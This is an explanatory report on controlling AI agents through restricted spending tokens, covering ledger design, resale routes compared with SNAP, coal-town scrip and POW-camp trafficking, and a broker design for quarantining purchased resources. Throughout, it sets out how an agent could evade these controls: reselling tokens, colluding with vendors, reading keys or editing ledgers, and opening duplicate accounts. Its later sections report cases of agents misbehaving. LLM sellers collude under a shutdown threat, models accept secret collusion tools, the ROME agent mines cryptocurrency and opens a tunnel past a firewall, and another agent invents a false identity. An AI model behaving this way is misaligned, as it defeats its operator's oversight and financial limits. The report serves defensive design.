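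A verifier must store each nonce for as long as the mandate is valid. Lan and colleagues could delete their nonces after 60 seconds, but an operator whose tokens last four weeks has to keep the spent identifiers for at least that long.

Honest agents also repeat requests, because they can't tell a lost reply from a failed payment. An agent that creates a new identifier for each attempt may pay twice for the same ten GPU-hours. It should reuse the original identifier, and the ledger should return the original result without charging again.

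### Cancelled allowances, restarts and new names

An operator can also cause double spending by reusing an allowance too soon. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent whose $200 hotel payment gets no reply. Pausing the agent stops new requests, but the hotel payment may still go through minutes later.

The same work describes a $500 trip budget from which one task has claimed a $300 allowance. If the operator cancels that task, the $300 stays reserved because some of it may already be on its way to a merchant. If the software released it immediately, other tasks could spend the full $500 and the original $300 could still go through, for a total of $800. The software can safely release an allowance that no task has claimed. A task must claim its allowance in a single indivisible step before it starts work, so that two tasks cannot claim the same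 money.

To close an account safely, the payment service stops accepting new payments and waits until each recorded payment has either finished or become impossible. Nandi and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that no payment can occur after that if every payment goes through the service and the service records each one before authorising it. The proof does not cover the rules for allowances, and the software does not yet automatically return unused money from a claimed allowance. An operator who cancels idle tokens and issues new ones would need a similar waiting period.

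Restarting could also give an agent extra tokens. If an agent crashes with 150 compute tokens left, it should restart with 150, not with a new grant of 600. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for budgets of text tokens, the kind that language models process. A trusted program divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one a budget only once. Retrying, restarting, changing the plan or renaming the agent cannot renew that budget. The agent also cannot add subtasks that come with their own budgets, so it cannot collect more grants by registering duplicates.

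An agent still needs some resources to recover from failures, since otherwise one broken connection could end the whole job. Chen and colleagues set aside a recovery pool at the start, which all subtasks share and nothing can refill. They also limit the number of recovery attempts. If every failure brought new resources, an attacker could cause failures on purpose to keep the agent spending.

The ledger checks that the parts always add up to the original cap:

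H = S + P + A₁ + A₂ + A₃

Here H is the cap, S is what the agent has spent (not the face value of scrip, as in earlier formulas), and P is the amount reserved for calls in progress. The rest is unspent money in the subtasks' accounts (A₁), the general pool (A₂) and the recovery pool (A₃). With a cap of 600, S, P, A₁, A₂ and A₃ could be 200, 40, 100, 200 and 60. Any action that raises their sum above 600 has created extra tokens.

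### Keeping the ledger and keys out of reach

All these defences fail if the agent can read the signing key and create tokens that pass every check, or if it can edit the ledger and raise its own balance. This is a realistic concern because an agent that writes and runs code may be able to read files the operator never meant it to use.

Nandi and colleagues require that agents have no access to the payment service's key or records, but they acknowledge that an early prototype broke this requirement. In that prototype, which they tried with Stripe's test service before their main tests, the program standing in for the agent ran under the same user account as the payment service, so it could have read both. CIcash keeps its key in a separate process and gives the language model no tool for raising its own budget. But its sample configuration stores the ledger and the wallet as files on the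 local disk, and an agent that can run commands under the same account might open them directly.

The operator should therefore keep the ledger and keys on a separate machine, or at least under an account that the agent's code cannot use. The agent needs to check its balance and request payments, but it doesn't need to create tokens, change limits or delete records. A dedicated signing service or hardware device can sign approved messages without revealing the key. The operator can also use separate services to issue and redeem tokens, so that someone who breaks into the redemption service cannot issue more.

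Separation doesn't help if another payment credential is available. In a simulation by Nandi and colleagues, a run in which one payment bypassed the service spent 300 cents and a run without that payment spent 200, but the service's records were identical. Comparing those records with the provider's complete bill would reveal the difference, but only after the money had been spent.

### If attackers could forge signatures

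Lan and colleagues assumed that attackers cannot forge signatures, as did Aviv and colleagues in their analysis of AP2. An attacker who found a practical way to break a token system's signature algorithm could mint tokens or alter their limits without stealing a key.

A central ledger would limit the damage from forgery. A forged token with a made-up serial number would fail because the ledger would have no record of it. A forged payment request could still spend an agent's real balance but not increase it. Vendors that accept signed tokens without consulting a ledger would have no such protection. An operator can prepare by making the signature algorithm easy to replace and keeping token lifetimes short. If tokens are valid for four weeks, all the old ones will have expired four weeks after the switch.

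## Resale, barter and dishonest merchants

A secure ledger and a signing key can ensure that only the agent spends its tokens, but not that it spends them for its own work. The agent may still exchange restricted tokens for cash or ineligible goods, usually at a discount, which is called trafficking. The rate it gets is the r in the ceiling M + rS.

### Selling a token without handing it over

In the week-long example, the agent can turn its tokens into money without transferring any of them.

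The simplest way for an agent to turn tokens into money is to buy eligible goods for someone else. Suppose a stranger wants 100 GPU-hours, which the provider sells for $200. The agent orders them with 200 compute tokens, gives the stranger the login and receives $120 in a digital wallet that the operator doesn't know about. The ledger shows an ordinary purchase from the right provider, and the $120 appears only in the wallet's records. The provider's logs might show a login from an unfamiliar address or a program unrelated to the experiment, but the operator can see those logs only if the provider shares them.

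Data is harder to control because the agent can sell it and still keep it. Suppose the agent spends 100 data tokens on a data licence it needs anyway, then sells copies of the data to three buyers for $40 each. It has made $120 from $100 worth of tokens, so r is 1.2. Selling the copies breaks the licence, but the ledger shows only one legitimate purchase. The vendor could trace a copy to the agent only if it found one and had hidden a mark in the files that identified the buyer.

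The agent could also sell a service. If it uses 50 GPU-hours, worth $100, to transcribe recordings for a client who pays $150, r is 1.5, because the client is paying for the agent's work as well as the computing time. The provider's bill shows only that the GPUs were busy. The operator might notice the client's files crossing the network, or find that the agent produced few results for the hours it redeemed.

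When r is above 1, the restriction no longer limits that part of the agent's spending. This doesn't make scrip worse than money, since an agent with cash could buy the same data or GPU time and resell it in the same way.

The last route requires a dishonest redeemer. The agent orders $300 worth of licences, and the vendor sends a worthless file or nothing. The vendor bills the operator for $300, passes $180 to the agent and keeps $120. The order, receipt and bill all match because the agent and the vendor are working together, so to detect the fraud the operator would have to notice that no large download took place.

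Refunds can also turn scrip into cash. American food-benefit rules forbid people to buy drinks, throw away the contents and return the containers for the cash deposit. An agent could similarly book GPU time with scrip, cancel it and ask for the refund in dollars. The provider would have a clear record of this.

### Company scrip, camp money and cigarettes

When many people want cash, restricted tokens can resell for most of their face value, as scrip did in coal towns. A 1908 federal investigation of West Virginia, cited in Fishback (1986), *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, found that saloons, independent storekeepers and others bought scrip for 65% to 85% of its face value and used it to buy provisions at the company store. At those rates, the ceiling in the running example would be between $685 and $865.

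Fishback's explanation for the discount is that miners often sold scrip to pay for services the company did not offer. Scrip was also an advance on wages that the company would otherwise pay in cash on payday, so a miner who sold it was in effect taking out an expensive short-term loan. High prices at the company store do not explain the discount, since food cost only 4.2% more there than at independent stores, according to *The Company Town*, an article on the economic history site EH.net.

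e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia, gives similar figures. Traders took a discount of at least 25%, while nearby independent stores often accepted scrip for goods at a discount of 10% to 30%. Most companies banned the sale of scrip, and in 1925 a state law made it non-transferable. Independent stores then used it less. But a miner could still buy flour with scrip and sell the flour.

Prison camps used restricted money for a purpose closer to containment. During the First World War, several countries issued special money to prisoners of war, often with a hole in the middle so that anyone could recognise it. The captors did not want prisoners to have cash for bribing guards or travelling after an escape. The wording of a later German voucher, reproduced by the online coin and banknote catalogue Numista, states that only prisoners could pay with it, only designated outlets could accept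 it, and only the camp's cash office could exchange it for legal money.

In *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*, Radford (1945) describes how prisoners traded without useful money. Radford was held in camps for officers in Italy and Germany, where everyone received similar rations and Red Cross parcels. Within about a month, the prisoners were quoting prices in cigarettes. They could have a garment washed for two cigarettes or a portrait drawn for thirty. They used German marks only to settle gambling debts.

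Prisoners could also use cigarettes to bribe guards. At a large camp in Moosburg, a few cigarettes were enough for a sentry to let one or two men visit another compound. Much of the coffee from the parcels reached black-market cafés in Munich, and some French prisoners were said to have earned substantial sums in marks. The captors could control which notes prisoners held, but prisoners could still use goods as money.

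GPU time could become a currency among AI agents, as cigarettes have in prisons, because one hour on a given chip is much like another and many agents can use it. But agents can't store GPU time. Prepaid computing credit that never expires would work better as a currency, so an operator has a reason to let tokens buy machine hours but not credit.

The US armed forces tried to stop outsiders from holding restricted money. From 1946 until the early 1970s, they paid many troops overseas in military payment certificates, which shops on American bases accepted in place of dollars. The aim was to keep dollars out of local black markets, but the certificates circulated there too. The forces responded with surprise conversion days, when they confined troops to base, exchanged their certificates for a new design and cancelled the old ones. Local traders lost their money unless they found a soldier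 who would exchange their notes.

This lowers r by making a token risky to buy. A trader who sees a one-in-five chance that a certificate will become worthless before he can use it will pay at most 80 cents on the dollar. With a central ledger, the method would add little, because a stranger who deals with the agent holds the goods, not the tokens. The nearest equivalent would be moving GPU jobs to new machines without warning. The experiment could resume from its last saved state, but the stranger would lose access until the agent passed on the new login.

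### How much food-benefit trafficking there is

The United States has the most detailed figures on trafficking, though they are less solid than they look. Wilson (2021), in *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, estimated how much of the programme's benefits stores exchanged for cash or ineligible goods between 2015 and 2017. SNAP redemptions averaged about $65 billion a year. The study, which USDA commissioned, gives two sets of results:

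| | Broad definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stores that USDA had permanently disqualified | Count as traffickers whatever the reason | Count only if the reason was trafficking and any appeal failed |
| Benefits trafficked per year | $1.27 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Share of all benefits | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Share of stores that trafficked | 14.3% | 12.7% |

USDA's web page *The Extent of Trafficking in SNAP*, which summarises the study, combines $1.27 billion with 1.6% and 12.7%. These figures are based on different definitions and should not be combined.

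Wilson calculated the estimates in four steps:

1. List the stores that investigators had visited undercover, together with those that a computer system had flagged for suspicious card transactions.
2. Find the share of these stores that had trafficked.
3. Adjust that share to represent all stores, by giving more weight to kinds of store that were under-represented on the list. The adjustment uses five factors: store type, ownership, local poverty, how urban the area is, and the amount of benefits the store redeems.
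4. Assume that a small store that trafficked did so with 90% of the benefits it redeemed, and a large store with 40%.

GAO's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018) had already criticised this method. The list contains only stores that had attracted suspicion, and nobody knows how well the adjustment corrects for that. The 90% and 40% figures come from conversations in the 1990s with investigators, who disagreed about the true percentages but generally thought these were too high. USDA had never checked the figures against its transaction records.

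For 2012 to 2014, USDA had reported about $1 billion a year. GAO looked at the appendices, which tested different samples of stores and different rules for choosing the sample. Those estimates ranged from $960 million to $4.7 billion. A random sample of all stores would be more reliable, but USDA estimated that it would cost between $11.5 million and $38 million, compared with about $67,000 for the existing method.

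The estimate could be too high, since a list of suspects and the 90% assumption both tend to exaggerate trafficking. It could also be too low. Wilson notes that some stores traffic only with people they know, which makes them hard to catch undercover. The method is also aimed at stores that take part in the exchange, so it would largely miss a household that bought food with its benefits and sold it to a neighbour, which the law also counts as trafficking.

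By this measure, small stores accounted for more than 95% of trafficking under either definition, though they took in only about 15% of benefits. About a quarter of small grocers trafficked, compared with almost no supermarkets. Part of the difference may come from how USDA looks for offenders, since GAO found that USDA did not put large stores on its watch list. A shopkeeper can also pay a customer $50 for the use of a card, then use it to buy $100 of stock at a supermarket. The supermarket has made a genuine sale, so its records look normal.

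GAO estimated that the rate fell from 3.8 cents per dollar of benefits in 1995 to 1.0 cent in 2005. During those years, electronic cards replaced paper coupons, which gave investigators a record of every transaction. Under the broad definition, the rate had doubled by the 2015 to 2017 period. Wilson suggests that the growing number of convenience stores may have contributed to the increase.

No newer official estimate exists. GAO reports that USDA first postponed its next study to 2026 and, as of July 2025, had not settled on a date. More recent figures describe enforcement:

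- USDA's *Break the Rules, Pay the Price* (2026) lists 14,608 investigations and 2,136 disqualifications, for all kinds of violation, among 265,427 stores in the 2025 fiscal year.
- After an operation in Los Angeles in July 2026, USDA (2026) charged 33 stores. Six had paid cash for benefits, and 27 had exchanged them for beer, liquor, a vape or other ineligible goods.
- In September 2026, an operation in New York led to action against 170 stores, as The Gilmer Mirror's *USDA’s Operation SNAP Back Hits the Five Boroughs* (2026) reports.

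These operations target suspicious stores, so they cannot show whether trafficking has increased. A separate USDA review of state records (2026) found at least $3 billion a year in potential fraud, waste and abuse, but it looked at who receives benefits, including duplicate and deceased recipients, and did not estimate trafficking.

Resale also makes restricted money worth stealing. Hager (2026), in *Scammers Are Stealing Millions From Food Stamp Recipients*, puts thefts from benefit accounts at $470 million in a year. Criminals copy the cards' magnetic stripes, empty the accounts and resell what they buy. The figure relies on data from Propel, which runs an app for SNAP recipients, because the government has stopped tracking these thefts.

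r is the price that somebody gets for each dollar of benefits they traffic, and none of these percentages measures it. In GAO's example of a store that pays $50 for $100 in benefits, r is 0.5, and the street price of food stamps mentioned earlier puts it at about 0.65. The 2% figure is the share of all benefits that people traffic, so it doesn't limit what a single agent might sell.

### What determines the resale price

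A sale requires a price that suits both sides. For each dollar of face value, let v be what the goods are worth to the buyer and u what the token is worth to the holder if it keeps it. Each side also has a cost c of finding a partner, a chance p of getting caught and a penalty F if that happens. The limits are:

highest price the buyer will pay = v − c − p·F

lowest price the holder will accept = u + c + p·F

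The buyer and the holder can have different values of c, p and F. If the buyer's limit is higher than the holder's, they can agree on a price between the two limits.

Suppose the goods are worth 90 cents to a buyer who spends 5 cents finding a seller and has a 5% chance of a $2 penalty. The buyer will pay at most 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.10, or 75 cents. A family that values its benefits at 85 cents on the dollar will not sell. For an agent that has finished its experiment, u may be zero. If searching also takes it almost no effort and penalties do not affect it, it will accept any price above zero. With several buyers competing, it could get close to 75 cents.

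A dishonest merchant can pay more because, in a false sale, the operator pays the merchant the full dollar and the merchant delivers nothing. This makes v equal to 1 even if nobody wants the goods. Only the merchant's costs and the risk of getting caught limit what the merchant will pay.

In SNAP that risk appears small. *It's Not a SNAP*, in the convenience-store trade magazine *NACS Magazine*, reports that USDA sanctioned 795 stores for trafficking in fiscal year 2024. Wilson's strict estimate for 2015 to 2017 implies about 39,500 trafficking stores, or roughly 50 for every one sanctioned. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different years and the estimate may be too high.

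All but six of the 795 permanently lost the right to accept SNAP, which is a severe penalty for a store that depends on benefits. Fines have been less of a threat. GAO found that between 2007 and 2017 USDA imposed only 40 trafficking fines in place of disqualification, worth $1.5 million in total. In 2012 USDA proposed a new penalty that it expected to raise $174 million a year, but by July 2025 the latest version of the rule had been delayed until December 2026.

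The same arithmetic applies to a data vendor in the running example. A false sale of 300 tokens at r = 0.6 earns the vendor $120. Suppose the vendor also makes $2,000 a year in honest profit from the operator and would lose a year of that if caught. The false sale is unprofitable on average if the chance of detection is 10%, because the expected loss is $200, but profitable at 5%, where the expected loss falls to $100. A vendor that rarely sells to this operator has less to lose, which is a reason to keep the list of vendors short and give each one regular business.

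### What changes when the holder is an AI agent

An agent can contact hundreds of possible buyers overnight for very little money, so finding one should cost less. It could also split a large sale into small ones that attract less attention. Bargaining may go less smoothly, since markets made up of language models have been slow to reach competitive prices in experiments.

Demand is also strong for the eligible goods, such as GPU time and access to advanced models, and some buyers already use unauthorised sellers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen access keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service and reselling that access. Cloud companies' terms also commonly forbid customers to sell promotional credits. Such sales are private, and there seems to be no reliable measure of the discount, so the r of 0.6 in the running example could be far off for GPU time.

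A fine means little to an agent with no money of its own, but a warning may still affect what it does, as Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded a metal over 30 rounds. The metal was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers tried to coordinate much more often when they could message one another. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the margins of error overlap, and the sellers who could message made less profit on average.

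Agrawal and colleagues then told the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licences. The average price fell to $86.24. In another version, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that did not keep healthy profit margins. That raised the price to $96.26, and adding the overseer lowered it only to $96.16. The threatened penalty lowered prices when the sellers had little reason to ignore it, but had almost no effect once they were under pressure to perform. An agent that is short of money and close to a deadline might likewise ignore a ban on selling tokens.

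A sale also needs a willing partner, which may be another agent. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept a secret advantage over other players in two games, a bluffing card game and one in which players shared an orchard and had to keep a river clean. Each model was offered either a private channel to one other player or a secret strategic hint. It was told that this was unfair to everyone else, and it could refuse without penalty.

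Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools in neutral language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the unfair offer but accepted the neutral one.

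A buyer is unlikely to describe the trade as trafficking. A request like "Could you run this job on your spare GPU-hours? We'll cover your costs" sounds like an ordinary favour between colleagues, so a model that refuses to sell its tokens might agree to it.

In the same experiment, one unwilling partner could prevent collusion, because both players had to agree before a tool became active. GPT-4.1 accepted every unfair offer, but it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hint, and Claude refused. Only 3% of those offers led to an alliance. Selling tokens would be easier, since an agent can ask someone else after each refusal. Neither experiment gave the models restricted tokens to sell, so the results show a willingness to collude in games and simulated markets, but not how often an agent would sell such tokens.

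Detection could be better than in food programmes, because an operator can record every command an agent runs on the operator's own machines, while no food programme could monitor a household that closely. Detection is weaker on rented machines, whose logs belong to the provider, and in the accounts of the people who pay the agent. Those people and the firms behind them can still lose money, so penalties for redeemers are likely to work better than penalties for the agent.

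### Countermeasures and their costs

No single measure closes every route:

| Route | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPU time for a stranger | The provider accepts logins only from the operator's network | The provider has to support this, and the agent cannot easily use outside tools |
| Selling copies of data | The vendor sends files to the operator's storage, and the operator limits outgoing transfers | Large legitimate transfers need approval, and small or disguised ones may still get through |
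| Selling a service | The operator blocks connections that the experiment does not need and reruns a sample of jobs | Some useful websites stop working, and the reruns use GPU time |
| A false sale | The operator checks the files before it pays the vendor | Vendors wait longer for their money and may raise prices |
| A cash refund | The provider returns tokens with their original expiry dates | Very little |

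To detect false sales, the operator can also compare what a merchant claims to have sold with what it could plausibly have delivered. *Waby v. United States* (2025) describes how USDA did this with a store called GI Joes. It had 173% more benefit transactions than comparable stores, but USDA concluded that it lacked both the expensive stock and the checkout equipment to make such large sales so quickly, and permanently disqualified it. An operator could similarly check whether a data vendor has enough data, or a compute provider enough GPUs, to justify its bills.

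Undercover buyers are another option. USDA says it makes nearly 50,000 undercover store visits a year. An operator could run decoy agents that ask vendors for cash, at far lower cost than sending a person. Most attempts would find nothing. According to GAO, 139 of the 1,955 cases that state and local police opened with USDA's help between 2012 and 2018 ended in permanent disqualification. Also, a vendor that deals only with agents it already knows would refuse the decoy.

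Checking risky merchants more often may not be worth the expense. USDA tried early reviews of 366 high-risk stores and removed more of them than under the normal five-year cycle, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the removed stores were already under investigation. USDA decided against more frequent reviews, although GAO points out that it never quantified the costs and benefits.

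Rerunning some of the agent's jobs works better against large diversions than small ones. Suppose the agent uses its 300 GPU-hours in thirty blocks of ten hours, and the operator reruns three blocks at random to see whether the results and running times are plausible. The reruns take 30 GPU-hours, which cost $60. The sample has about a 72% chance of including at least one sold block if the agent sold ten, but only a 10% chance if it sold one.

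An audit at the end of the week comes too late if the agent has already sold everything. The operator can limit the loss by issuing tokens in daily batches and checking each day's work before releasing the next batch. With 900 tokens over seven days, each batch is about 129 tokens. An agent that sold the whole first batch at r = 0.6 would make about $77 and, with its $100, have about $177 to spend freely. That is below the $200 limit considered earlier. If all 900 tokens were issued at once, staying within that limit would require an r of no more than about 0.11.

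The calculation assumes that the check catches the sale within a day and that the agent gets no more than 0.6. If the check took two days, the agent could reach about $254. Daily batches would also prevent the agent from reserving GPUs for the whole week in advance, which some providers discount.

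## Resources that the token balance does not record

An agent that never sells a token can still acquire more than its balance shows, because some goods are useful mainly for obtaining others. A rented computer can run almost any program. An account may let the agent order further services, and a credential, such as a password or a digital key, may give it access to systems that the operator never meant to include. The ledger records what each of these cost, but price is a poor measure of what the agent can do with them.

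### Correct purchases that widen an agent's powers

In the example of the $20 computer, an agent orders an isolated, read-only machine and receives one with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang prove that more careful payment checks cannot solve this. If the provider could deliver either version under the same order, price, mandate and receipt, a checker that uses only those records has to treat both deliveries alike, so it either admits the dangerous machine or refuses the safe one. Cloud companies already deal with part of the problem. On Amazon's cloud, permission to start a machine does not include permission to give it a particular role, and Google's cloud has a similar rule.

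A budget does not limit what an agent can get for free. Suppose an operator allows an agent only one helper program, and a provider offers helpers at no charge. The agent signs up under four names and gets four helpers. It has spent nothing, so its token balance is unchanged and it has stayed within any spending limit.

A refund can have a similar effect. Suppose the operator allows one working credential at a time. The agent buys one, gets a refund and buys another. If the provider never cancelled the first, the agent now has two working credentials and has paid for one. Issuing the refund in tokens stops an agent from turning scrip into cash, but it would not stop the agent from keeping the extra credential.

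Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An operator may be willing to let an agent read confidential files or publish on the web, but not both. Each permission would pass a check by itself, so the operator has to look at everything the agent holds.

### Six steps from request to use

Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat delivery and permission to use as separate events. A trusted program called a broker stands between the agent and the provider. If the agent in the week-long example wanted a GPU machine for ten hours, the purchase would go like this:

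1. **Propose.** The agent names the provider, the product, the purpose and the most powerful permissions the machine may have. The broker compares this with the operator's limits and signs a permit to place the order. The permit does not cover use of whatever arrives.
2. **Reserve.** The ledger sets aside 20 compute tokens.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker saves the order under a fixed identifier and sends it. If the connection fails, the broker repeats the order under the same identifier, so that the provider does not create two machines.
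4. **Quarantine.** The provider creates the machine but leaves it switched off or unreachable. The login goes into a vault that the agent cannot open.
5. **Resolve.** The broker finds out what the machine can actually do, including its role, its network access and whether it can create other machines. It reads this from the provider's live settings, not from the product description. If a setting is unclear, the broker assumes the most powerful possibility, or refuses to continue if it has no reliable upper limit.
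6. **Activate.** The broker adds the machine to everything the agent already holds and checks the whole set against the operator's limits. It repeats the check at the moment of activation, in case something has changed. The agent then receives a reference that works only through the broker, and never sees the login itself.

The checks continue after activation. The broker issues a separate permit before each action on the machine that the operator wants to control, such as sending data to a website, and checks the permit again as the action takes effect.

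Under these rules the $20 machine would stay in quarantine, because its settings reveal the administrator's credential. The four names would be traced to one agent, so the broker would activate no more than one helper. After a refund, the old credential would still count towards the limit until the provider proved that nobody could use it.

### What the design takes for granted

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, including that an agent cannot get around a limit by splitting an order into smaller ones. The proofs rest on eleven assumptions, and several would be hard to meet in practice. The broker has to handle every purchase, every delivery and every controlled action. The provider's information has to be authentic and cover every setting that matters. The broker also has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same agent.

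The last of these is the same problem an issuer faces when one agent registers for several grants. For the others, much depends on the provider. If the provider emails a password straight to the agent, quarantine has already failed, and Zhu and Wang would allow the purchase only through a gateway that keeps the resource unusable until the broker approves it.

Public standards contain little of the necessary information. Zhu and Wang listed 39 facts that their broker needs in order to activate a resource, then looked for each one in 32 parts of public sources, including AP2 and other protocols for AI agents. They found no entry for 1,230 of the 1,248 pairings of a fact with a part. An operator would therefore have to write a separate program to inspect each provider's settings.

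The largest gap is ordinary computer use. In the version that Zhu and Wang tested, the guarantee does not cover general command-line access or direct network connections. An agent that reproduces machine-learning experiments normally uses both throughout its work.

### Twenty safe cases and forty unsafe ones

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 fixtures, each a scripted sequence of events with a known correct outcome. The fixtures cover five kinds of resource: paid services, quotas of calls to a service, computing environments, credentials and child agents. Each kind has four safe cases and eight unsafe ones. The unsafe cases include a product that is more powerful than its description, an agent that splits an order among several names, and a repeated request that produces two resources.

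The program accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten at the point of use. A rejection counted only if it came at the expected stage and for the expected reason. A separately written checker agreed with all 60 results and also caught all 89 records that Zhu and Wang had tampered with.

For comparison, six simpler checks each used only part of the information, such as the price or the signed mandate. All six accepted every case, including the 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang built the cases to produce this result, so it illustrates their argument but does not measure how often real payment systems fail.

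Another test of the design used real software containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, on a local computer without network access. Ten safe configurations started and ten unsafe attempts did not. In a further test, parts of two coding tools, Codex and Gemini CLI, sent 18 scripted requests, none of them chosen by a language model. Both safe requests went through, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start.

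Tests like these are good at finding where a program departs from its specification, and they also show that the rules do not block every legitimate purchase. They cannot show how the program would handle an attack that nobody thought to include, a provider with an undocumented setting, or an agent that spends a night looking for a gap. The people who wrote the defence also chose the 40 unsafe cases, so the cases are not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they were, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

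### Turning computing time into money

Even if the broker works perfectly and the agent receives exactly the machine it ordered, the agent can still sell what it produces on that machine, like the transcripts in the earlier example. If the output of its 300 GPU-hours sells for $240, the 600 compute tokens have leaked at r = 0.4, although the agent resold none of them.

In general, if an hour of computing costs p dollars in tokens and produces output worth w dollars outside, then:

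r = w/p

Here w is $240/300, or 80 cents, and p is $2. With $100 in money, the agent's ceiling on free spending is 100 + 0.4 × 600, or $340, even if it cannot sell its data tokens. If it can also resell the machine hours directly, it will choose whichever route pays more, so the operator has to plan for the highest r available.

An agent can also get around a token's expiry date by using the token to produce something that lasts. The token may expire after four weeks, but the agent can keep a trained model, a set of generated images or a digital coin for as long as it likes.

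A case at two research supercomputer centres funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) shows how this works with a human holder. Supercomputer time resembles compute scrip because users receive it for a particular project and may not use it for anything else. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), an authorised user at the centres used his access to mine bitcoin, which means earning new coins by having computers solve a puzzle. He produced about 78 bitcoins at an estimated cost of more than $152,000.

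insideHPC's *Researcher Suspended for Mining Bitcoins with NSF-Funded Supercomputer* (2014) quotes an official report that valued the coins at $8,000 to $10,000, which puts r between about 0.05 and 0.07. At that rate, the 600 compute tokens would add no more than about $40 to the agent's spending money. Mining was a terrible use of a supercomputer, but the user was not paying for it. An agent with leftover tokens would be in the same position.

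The coins later rose in value. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* recorded an auction of bitcoin, apparently from the same case, that returned almost $820,000 to NSF, more than five times the cost of the computing. An operator who estimates r from today's prices can therefore be badly wrong if the agent can store what it makes.

### An AI agent that mined cryptocurrency

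At least one AI agent has reportedly done something similar. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

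The team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent ran code, and the model's logs recorded it starting the actions responsible. The agent had diverted GPU capacity to mining. It had also connected one of the servers to an outside computer, using a type of connection that can let someone bypass a firewall's restrictions on incoming traffic. Neither the instructions nor the tasks called for either action.

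The matching logs are fairly strong evidence that the agent's own actions caused the traffic. It is less clear how much the agent achieved, because the team does not report how much computing the agent diverted, whether it obtained any coins or who could have spent them. Nobody can calculate r without those figures. The team describes the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning but reports no experiment testing this explanation. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), which describes the mining as attempted, relays the paper's account and so is not independent confirmation.

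A token ledger would probably not have prevented the incident. The agent already had legitimate access to the GPUs, and an hour of mining uses the same allowance as an hour of training. Network monitoring exposed the mining at Alibaba and also helped in the NSF case, where staff at one centre noticed an open connection to a site outside the United States. An agent that made something less conspicuous than cryptocurrency and sent it out with its ordinary results might have gone unnoticed in both cases.

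### Which goods convert most easily

The choice of eligible goods affects how much an agent can gain from production. Two things matter most: how many different results the agent can produce with the good, and how many people would pay for one of them. The following order, from hardest to easiest to convert, rests on that reasoning and not on measured prices:

| Eligible good | What the agent could sell | What limits the sale |
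|---|---|---|
| One query to a named database | The answer | Few people have the same question |
| One run of an approved training program on approved data | The resulting model | The agent cannot choose what the program makes |
| A quota of calls to a specialised service, such as translation | Translations for other people | The service does only one kind of work |
| A quota of calls to a general language model | Text, code or analysis | The provider may block some requests or notice unusual ones |
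| GPU time without internet access | Almost anything the agent can compute | The output has to leave through a channel the operator controls |
| GPU time with internet access | The same, as well as live services and mining | Mainly demand and the agent's skill |

Datasets are an exception because the agent can sell copies to several buyers. Credentials and child agents have no fixed place in the order either. A key to a weather service is almost worthless to a stranger, while a key that can order more cloud machines may be worth more than all the GPU time in the example.

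An operator can lower r by choosing goods nearer the top of the table. Suppose the operator replaces 450 of the 600 compute tokens with tokens for runs of an approved training program, and the resulting models have no outside value. That leaves 150 tokens that buy general GPU time, so at r = 0.4 the agent's ceiling falls from $340 to $160 (100 + 0.4 × 150).

An agent that can run only approved programs is less flexible. Reproducing a published experiment often involves finding out why the original code does not work, and the agent cannot change the programs to find the fault. The 150 general tokens would have to cover all of that work, and the operator might guess wrong about how much there is.

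### Resources that cost no tokens

The agent may also obtain resources without spending a token. If it has tokens worth S dollars, pays p dollars an hour and gets F hours of GPU time from elsewhere, its total is:

S/p + F

The ledger records only the GPU-hours an agent buys with tokens. Suppose the operator issues enough tokens for 300 GPU-hours, and another provider gives each new customer 30 free GPU-hours. An agent that opened ten accounts with that provider could use 600 hours in all, twice what the operator intended, while the operator's records would show only 300.

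An agent could also earn money and buy anything with it. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra gave two agents a wallet, an email account and a simulated internet, and told them to make money by any means necessary. One agent started with 10,000 text tokens and the other with a million. They would "die" if they ran out, and each $100 they earned would buy a million more.

Neither agent earned anything. The agent with the small budget kept reminding itself to act lawfully and gave up on plans it could not afford. The other agent opened an account on a site that pays tips for small jobs and submitted five answers for a possible $10, but nobody approved them before the run ended. When a different site asked the agent for its real identity, it invented a name, a date of birth and a US address.

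Two runs are too few to show that the size of the budget caused the difference. Another language model simulated the internet and so decided which attempts succeeded, and both agents suspected they were in a simulation. The experiment is more useful for identifying routes to check. The agents looked at freelance work, surveys, sign-up bonuses and rewards for finding software bugs, none of which would appear in a token ledger.

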